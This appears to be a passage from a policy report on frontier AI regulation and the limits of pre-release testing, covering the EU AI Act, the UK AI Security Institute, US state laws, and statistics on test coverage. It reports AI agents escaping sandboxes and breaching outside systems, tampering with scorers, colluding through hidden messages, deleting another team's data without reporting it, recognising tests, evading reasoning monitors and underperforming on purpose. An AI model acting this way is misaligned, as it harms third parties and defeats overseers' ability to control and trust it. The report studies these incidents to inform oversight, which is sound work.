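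Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test. Article 55, however, requires companies to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Reading the Act to cover the incidents fits its purpose better, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was for sale. But a court could reasonably hold that Article 55 binds only companies that have put the model on the market. A law that explicitly required approval for internal deployment would avoid this dispute.

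Resources may limit the Office sooner than the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request in August. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Does the law burden people who pose little risk?

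Critics complain that the Act imposes costs on ordinary businesses that could never cause a catastrophe. Defenders usually reply that most AI systems fall outside the high-risk category, and that those inside it can do real harm to an applicant or a borrower even if they can't cause a catastrophe. The Omnibus also softened a staff training rule that had applied to every business using AI. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

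That reply is right about the spam filter but weaker for firms near the boundary of the high-risk category. A company with a simple recruitment tool has to work out whether Article 6(3) exempts the tool, document its reasoning, and register the tool even if it is exempt. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody has measured what they cost in practice. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission forecast compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission also expected the organisation using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

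These figures leave out the biggest expense for a new firm, which is building a quality management system. A study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the Commission in 2021 put the cost at €193,000 to €330,000. A company that already has such a system, as most makers of medical devices do, would pay far less. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms meet some of the requirements in a simpler way, and it describes the burden as heavier than expected but gives no figure. The objection therefore has some force for small vendors of hiring or credit software, but little for businesses that only use a chatbot.

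### Can companies be trusted to assess themselves?

Vendors that assess their own products have an interest in passing them. Defenders of self-assessment answer that Europe has long relied on it for many ordinary products, that outside checks on every hiring tool would create a backlog, and that a false declaration exposes the vendor to fines. The vendor must also keep its documentation for ten years, so an inspector can later compare what it promised with what it did.

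How much this deters depends on the chance of an inspection. Take a vendor with a turnover of €20 million. As a smaller firm it faces the lower of the two maximum fines, which here is 3 per cent of turnover, or €600,000. If compliance costs €12,000, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of the full fine is below

12,000 ÷ 600,000 = 2 per cent

If the vendor would also have to build a quality system for €193,000, the figure rises to about 34 per cent, and few regulators inspect that often. Compliance is better than this calculation suggests, because an order to withdraw the product could cost the vendor more than the fine, and most companies obey the law for other reasons too. Self-assessment still needs active inspectors, however, and 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for supervision.

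The case for self-assessment is much weaker for frontier models. Correcting the product and paying compensation might satisfy a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected, but would be little use after an attack with a biological weapon. The Code's independent evaluators give the company better evidence for its decision, but they cannot stop it from releasing a model.

### Do categories based on use suit general-purpose models?

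An inspector can learn little from an Annex III category about a model that can do thousands of things. The separate rules for models partly address this by requiring the company to examine Heron's most dangerous abilities, whatever its customers plan to do with it. Categories based on use are still necessary because whether a ranking tool treats women fairly depends partly on the job, the applicants and the employer's criteria, and the model's developer can't test for all of them.

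The two sets of rules fit together poorly when someone gives a general product a new purpose. For example, the owner of a 30-person firm might paste 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. Under Article 25, someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The owner might then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for a system whose workings they don't understand.

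The Omnibus requires the original provider to help in such cases with documentation, known faults and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A chatbot company can put such a sentence in its terms of use and avoid having to help the small firm. The rule protects developers from answering for uses they never intended and may discourage some careless uses, but it leaves the heaviest duties with the small firm, which is least able to carry them out.

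Agents make the boundary even harder to draw, because they act on a user's behalf and may switch from booking travel to screening applicants within an hour. The Commission tries to cover them in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers may not fit any category in Annex III. Officials would then have to rely on the rules for models, and lawyers disagree about how far those rules apply before release.

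## What do voluntary testing and disclosure laws achieve?

The EU's AI Office can legally require access to a model, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has to request it. AISI has learned a lot from voluntary access, but in September 2026 it lost early access for 17 days at the request of a foreign government. Several American states rely on disclosure laws, which make some of the companies' safety promises legally binding. Under both voluntary testing and disclosure laws, the developer decides whether to release a model.

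### How AISI tests models it has no right to see

Rishi Sunak set up AISI in November 2023, when he was prime minister. He said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". AISI tests models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before their wider release, according to Eastern Eye.

Developers also benefit from voluntary testing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. They work with Britain's security agencies, so they may know of threats that a company does not. A developer may also hope that cooperating will make compulsory testing seem unnecessary.

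Much of the published work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) concerns hacking. In a capture-the-flag test, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI also simulates attacks in which the model must complete many steps in order, as a real intruder would. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that by December two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

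Other tests look at what models do without being told to. Eastern Eye reports that some models tried to carry out cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid their actions. In another experiment, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the researchers' countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running the test and one of the human operators.

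Early testing lets developers fix faults before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. They add that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, several of which use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Nobody knows how many of the faults the developers would have found themselves, but a second team with different expertise will usually find some that the first missed.

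AISI can't require a developer to act on what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about safety. If AISI concluded that Heron, the imaginary frontier model, could help a novice make a biological weapon, it could warn ministers or publish its findings, but the company could still release Heron if it thought the risk acceptable. The company could also decline to share its next model, which gives AISI a reason to be tactful.

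### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the White House asked the frontier laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. The same month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. British officials had no legal means of getting the models.

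The US administration then reversed its decision and let American developers share unreleased models with AISI again, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take its access for granted.

It is less clear that a British law would have solved the problem. A developer with a legal duty to give AISI early access would have had to defy the White House or postpone its British launch. British customers could have tolerated a 17-day delay, but in September nobody knew the request would end so soon.

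### Why the UK government resists a legal duty

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December. He argued that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) reports that he also said legislation would be no simple cure for the dangers. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that Reynolds pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. Constantin reports that officials have a narrower worry, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

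Reynolds is right that the UK has little leverage over where companies train their models or how they use them internally, but it has more over what they sell in Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold there. The EU already requires companies to evaluate their most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed its code of practice. But the EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a company would give up much more by leaving its market.

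How much a law would reduce access therefore depends on what it required. A British licence with its own tests and a long wait might well lead a company to launch elsewhere first. A duty to give AISI the same access that most developers already give voluntarily would add little work, and the law could accept tests by US agencies where they covered the same dangers. The September episode also weakens the officials' argument, because AISI lost its access when there was no British regulator to object to.

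Other parts of the British state sound more worried than Reynolds. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and stressed that no country could deal with AI alone.

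The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. It would remove the fear of losing access, but only if the United States joined. Byrne's committee also wants a global convention, but recommends acting at home in the meantime. The committee found ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims and halt a deployment.

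### The White House accord

The United States has a voluntary scheme separate from the government's early review of new models. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. (Later official statements name SpaceX in place of xAI.) The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

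President Donald Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text also had no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in early December, and Stan lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | What the promise leaves open |
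|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the findings |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How long the timetable can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who judges whether the standards are high enough |
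| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

The deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging the quality of the audit will be much harder. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly firm, giving it a narrow task and keeping the results private.

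There are no penalties for missing a deadline. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might face a claim that it deceived its customers, which the Federal Trade Commission handles in the United States. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. The administration has also asked for more since September. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

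Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described the accord as a start. It could be a first step toward a law if the auditors' reports give Congress evidence for one, but it could also give opponents a reason to wait. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

### What the state laws add

California's Senate Bill 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

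A company covered by the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework. For example, a developer would break the law if it promised in its framework to test for biological weapons before every release, then skipped the test to meet a launch date. A company may change its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses what to promise. The law sets no maximum level of risk, so a company that publishes a vague framework and follows it is legally safer than one that publishes a strict framework and violates it once. Companies' lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend vague frameworks. Publicity gives companies a reason to publish stricter ones, since customers and journalists can compare them, but few customers are likely to read them.

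California also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported.

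New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to much the same companies and also requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this rule, leaving a law mainly about disclosure.

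New York also plans to test models itself, which could give the state evidence that doesn't come from the companies. But unless the state can require access before release, its testers will need the developers' consent, as AISI does, or have to wait until a model is on sale. Illinois's frontier law is broadly similar to the other two.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of California's duties, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3 per cent. For the largest developers, it is trivial. The laws probably influence these companies more through embarrassment and lawsuits, since a published framework gives an injured person's lawyer a standard to hold the company to.

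### Have companies kept their promises?

The best systematic evidence concerns earlier promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of them scoring zero.

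These scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about how, partly to avoid helping thieves, would still score zero. But outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that does nothing, which is a serious defect in a system that relies on public promises.

Companies have also disagreed with outsiders about what they promised. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety document weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, and Google replied that it was honouring them. No court or regulator was responsible for settling the dispute.

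The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised more serious doubts. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, staff had voiced concerns about the security of the company's models months earlier and been ignored. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. In a September letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack.

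The best evidence that voluntary testing can stop a release is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved the model without an order from a regulator, even though its competitors could benefit.

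This shows that a company's own tests can stop a release even when competition is fierce, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so reliably. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the July attack, and another scandal might have hurt it more than a delay. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A voluntary system is harder to rely on when a company is short of money, far behind its rivals and out of the news. Such a company would also be the least likely to announce that its tests had gone badly.

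California's law did not itself require OpenAI to shelve the model, but by September it did require the company to follow its own published framework. If releasing the model would have broken that framework, OpenAI had a legal reason to hold it back as well as a voluntary one.

### Are other countries making testing compulsory?

Japan's 2025 AI law is meant to promote the technology. It relies on government guidance and companies' cooperation, with no fines. South Korea's stricter AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

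India may go further and require safety tests before very powerful models are released. The electronics and IT ministry was considering this in November 2026, according to the Gujarati-language newspaper Akila News, but the government had not made a decision by then. The newspaper expected a consultation paper in December, with about 60 days for comments, and possibly legislation in Parliament's budget session. Regulators of banking, the stock market and telecoms might also write their own rules. In March 2024 the ministry introduced a similar requirement, telling companies to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public, but dropped it two weeks later after the industry protested.

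In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including testing before deployment. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it chose instead to rely mainly on existing laws and announced an AI safety institute to study the risks.

These four countries are fairly typical in having AI policies but few ways to check or stop a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to 31 August 2026. It graded each country on 22 indicators, such as incident reporting and independent verification, from S (highest) to D (lowest), and treated an S or A as a sign of relatively stable arrangements.

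About two-thirds of the 24 countries had well-established arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40 per cent, or at most nine countries, had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth, or perhaps five countries, had them for controlling deployment and reducing risks.

The researchers graded arrangements they could find in public documents, so a country with a well-written policy and no staff could look better than one whose security services test models in secret. They warn against reading the results as a ranking. The World Internet Conference is based in China, and contributors to the study included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate them. The study measures whether countries have prepared for AI risks, not whether the better-prepared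 ones suffer less harm, so it can't settle whether compulsory testing works better than voluntary testing.

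## What can testing before release find, and what does it miss?

Testing before release finds faults well but gives only weak evidence that none are left. A model can pass thousands of trials and still fail often enough to matter once millions of people use it, and newer models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. In 2026, AI agents that developers were still testing broke into outside organisations' systems, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent those breaches.

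### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What goes in | What testers measure | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Hard tasks, such as breaking into a practice system, usually with safeguards off | The share of tasks the model completes | The model failed at these tasks with the tools and time it had |
| Attacks on safeguards | Disguised harmful requests, or hostile instructions hidden in a web page | The share of attacks that succeed | These attackers failed within their budget |
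| Simulated work | Office or coding jobs, some of them impossible or with a tempting shortcut | How often the model cheats, deceives or exceeds its task | The model behaved well in these situations |
| Trials with people | Volunteers, some with the model and some without it | The difference between the groups' results | The model gave these people little measurable help |

Tests of dangerous abilities are meant to measure the most a model can do. A high score is a warning, but it doesn't necessarily stop a release. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model.

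Biology is harder to test because testers don't want a model to practise on a real pathogen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. For another test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. A model can't have memorised unpublished results, but they are scarce, and each of the 21 makes up nearly 5 per cent of the test. Neither test shows directly whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

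OpenAI tests safeguards by using other AI models as attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed set came from an attacker that it had not used to train GPT-6 Astra, which helps to show whether the model can resist unfamiliar attackers. In a harder test, the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI also tested whether hostile instructions in outside material, such as a web page, could divert the model from its task. The model resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent, but about one in 480 still succeeded.

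Testing a model on simulated work is meant to show how it behaves when nobody is asking it to do harm. On 1 December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 safety benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test for cheating uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Differences that large are useful to a customer or regulator even if the figures don't match the rates in ordinary use.

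OpenAI ran a much larger simulation, based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A monitor that reads this reasoning might therefore raise fewer flags even if the model behaved no better. Forkast reports that monitoring based only on the model's actions worked better on Astra than on Sol, so the change in what Astra writes in its reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole drop in flags.

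Trials with people come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they are slow and often inconclusive. Suppose 80 volunteers with no training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task, and half of them are given access to Heron, the imaginary frontier model. Ten of the 40 with Heron succeed, against six of the 40 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −7 to +27, so Heron might have helped a great deal or not at all. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points either way would take nearly 500 people in each group. A company with only the smaller trial could not rule out the danger, and neither could the developers whose biological tests were inconclusive in 2025.

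### How much a clean result proves

If a model fails in a proportion *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate by asking how high *p* could be before a clean result became a less than 1-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Ten thousand clean trials therefore still allow a failure rate of 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. If people went on to use the model 100 million times, that would mean

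0.0003 × 100,000,000 = 30,000 failures

A model that never fails in testing could have a failure rate of zero or one too low for the tests to detect. That uncertainty may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer. If a failure is usable help with a weapon, a regulator might want the rate below one in a billion, and showing that would take three billion trials without a failure.

A test can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500. If such runs were scattered at random, a batch of 10,000 would have about a 65 per cent chance of containing none.

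However, four of the six came from the same flawed scenario, and the 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial is independent. Gray Swan's test has the same limitation. Its 25 scenarios with five repeats give at least 125 runs, and a model that never cheated in 125 runs would have an upper bound of 2.4 per cent on its cheating rate. But if a model does the same thing every time it meets a given scenario, the repeats add no information, and the bound for 25 independent trials is about 12 per cent.

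The rule also assumes that the trials are representative of real use. Users bring situations that testers did not think of. Attackers search for weaknesses and share what they find, so a request that would almost never come up by chance can become common within days. Tests can also overstate error rates. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates on them are higher than in ordinary use.

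### Why a model may be able to do more than its tests show

A model may fail a test because it lacked time, tools or a skilled person to set up the task, so its score reflects the testers' effort as well as its own ability. Testers might give Heron an hour and a basic set of hacking tools, while a criminal group gives it a month and software built for the purpose. Testers without access to the weights may also see refusals that an attacker could remove.

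Even experienced outsiders can run short of time and access. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, two staff from the evaluation organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an initial two-day visit that grew to six days after the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to study this one incident, which is close to the earlier estimate of what the US testing centre could spend on each new model.

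The same investigation found another reason why tests understate ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and together they did things that none of them could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would miss this cooperation. It would also miss how one agent's discovery spreads to the rest, which means that their failures are not independent.

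Scores can overstate ability too. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool or tamper with it. A model that succeeds this way scores highly on tasks it has not solved, although it has shown a different and perhaps more worrying skill.

A model, or the way it is used, can also change after the test. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September the model was powering "dots", agents that run all the time. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the card, but other companies build products on the same model without publishing anything comparable. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can also give a model new skills or weaken its refusals.

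### When a model recognises the test

Tests of behaviour are useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, later found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort. The true figure may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

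According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned. Evaluators rarely say this about their own results, and a regulator could not reasonably treat those results as a pass.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on most alignment tests were about the same. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

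That may be too pessimistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave just as well elsewhere. But test scores can't show whether a model behaves well everywhere or only when observed, and the second possibility gets harder to dismiss as models recognise tests more often.

A headline result from September has the same weakness. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a new test to see whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is evidence of improvement, but six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

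Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice system has shown that it can, however it interpreted the situation. A low score is weaker evidence because the model might have held back. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught, though OpenAI did not report that it had done so unprompted.

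Models also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet. One model, Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real and published the package. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is at stake can still do real damage if that belief is wrong.

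### At what stage did the 2026 breaches happen?

The developers' own accounts place the best-documented breaches before or outside any public release of the models for that use.

| Incident | Models | Stage | How the agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | An internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal evaluation, after related episodes in training from May | They exploited an unknown software flaw |
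| Anthropic and three organisations, from April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Evaluations run with an outside partner | A configuration error left internet access open |
| Meta and one company, disclosed in August | Muse Spark 1.1 | Evaluation by an outside firm | The same kind of error |
| Australian government and other websites, March to September | OpenAI agents | Unsettled, possibly an evaluation | They used outside services to get around limits on web access |

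According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training could not reach some files it needed and tried to get onto the internet through a service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, agents had succeeded, partly by using information they had left for one another on an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, fixed some of the problems and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

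On 8 July the agents began exploiting another flaw in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find out how to beat the test. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

A check at release would not have examined the prototype that did most of the work in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the other model, was published on 9 July, before the attack, so an official reading it that day could not have learned about the attack. A duty to report incidents in training might have revealed the earlier warnings.

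The breaches at Anthropic and Meta had a simpler cause. Irregular, a firm that runs security tests, had left its test machines connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious Anthropic case, Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it recognised that the target was real and carried on. Anthropic's latest research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its own case. According to The News, Irregular said Meta's case was the same problem and involved no sandbox escape.

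Government testers have had similar trouble. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that in a study by the UK's AISI, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Moving tests from companies to the state would not be enough to remove the danger.

It is less clear at what stage the attacks on Australian government websites happened. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces. They found that the agents had probably started with research tasks on public health and other data, "possibly as part of an evaluation". The agents' methods had erased some records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive information.

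Known breaches are probably a small part of the total. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in testing and real use, including unsuccessful attempts to get past controls. Most are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes when companies run hundreds of thousands of tests.

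These incidents are a strong argument against relying on a single decision at release. They also point to a risk of compulsory testing, since a law that required more tests of hacking ability would lead to more runs like these unless it also required secure places to hold them. A useful rule would require an outsider to check the test environment before the first run, give a named person the authority to stop it, and require the company to report any escape. The regulator would not need to predict what the finished model can do.

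There is still a case for checking models at release, because release gives many more people access to the same abilities. A few hundred agents inside one company did serious damage in three days, and a public launch could make those abilities available to thousands of people who want to do more damage.

### What imperfect tests still catch

The limits on what a clean result proves do not apply to a failed one. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of uses, 500 independent trials have a better than 99 per cent chance of showing it at least once:

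1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Many serious faults are at least that common, and developers do find them. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the new models were easier to jailbreak in some respects and made them more cautious about high-risk requests. It also found that they more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its alignment tests.

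Critics of testing reply that a pass creates false confidence, and that a government certificate would make this worse. This is a real danger, mainly when people treat a pass as proof of safety. An authority can instead allow only a limited release after a model passes, then wider use as evidence accumulates. Even tests that miss rare failures are useful, because they can find common ones before customers do.

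### What monitoring after release adds

Once a model is released, its developer can observe far more cases than any tester could stage, and those cases come from real use. Suppose Heron fails dangerously once in a million uses and handles 10 million uses a day. Ten thousand trials before release would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. After release, the fault would occur about ten times a day, so a monitor that caught only half the cases would probably find it on the first day.

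OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It based this system on its internal one, which alerts staff who can stop the work. Such monitoring can also catch problems that begin after testing, for instance when a customer connects the model to a new tool.

Someone still has to read the alerts. If Heron's monitor wrongly flagged one harmless use in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 false alarms a day alongside five real ones. Reviewers would soon come to expect false alarms, and a second automatic filter would have to discard most of them while keeping the real ones. OpenAI's June alert was correct and reached the right people, but they let the test continue.

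Monitoring is also becoming harder, for the same reason as testing. As models get better at evading monitors that read their reasoning, developers will have to rely more on monitoring what the models do. Companies also report misbehaviour inconsistently. According to CTech, OpenAI said in September that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for disclosing misbehaviour in training, testing and use. Without a standard, a regulator can't tell whether a company reports few incidents because its model is safer or because its monitoring misses more.

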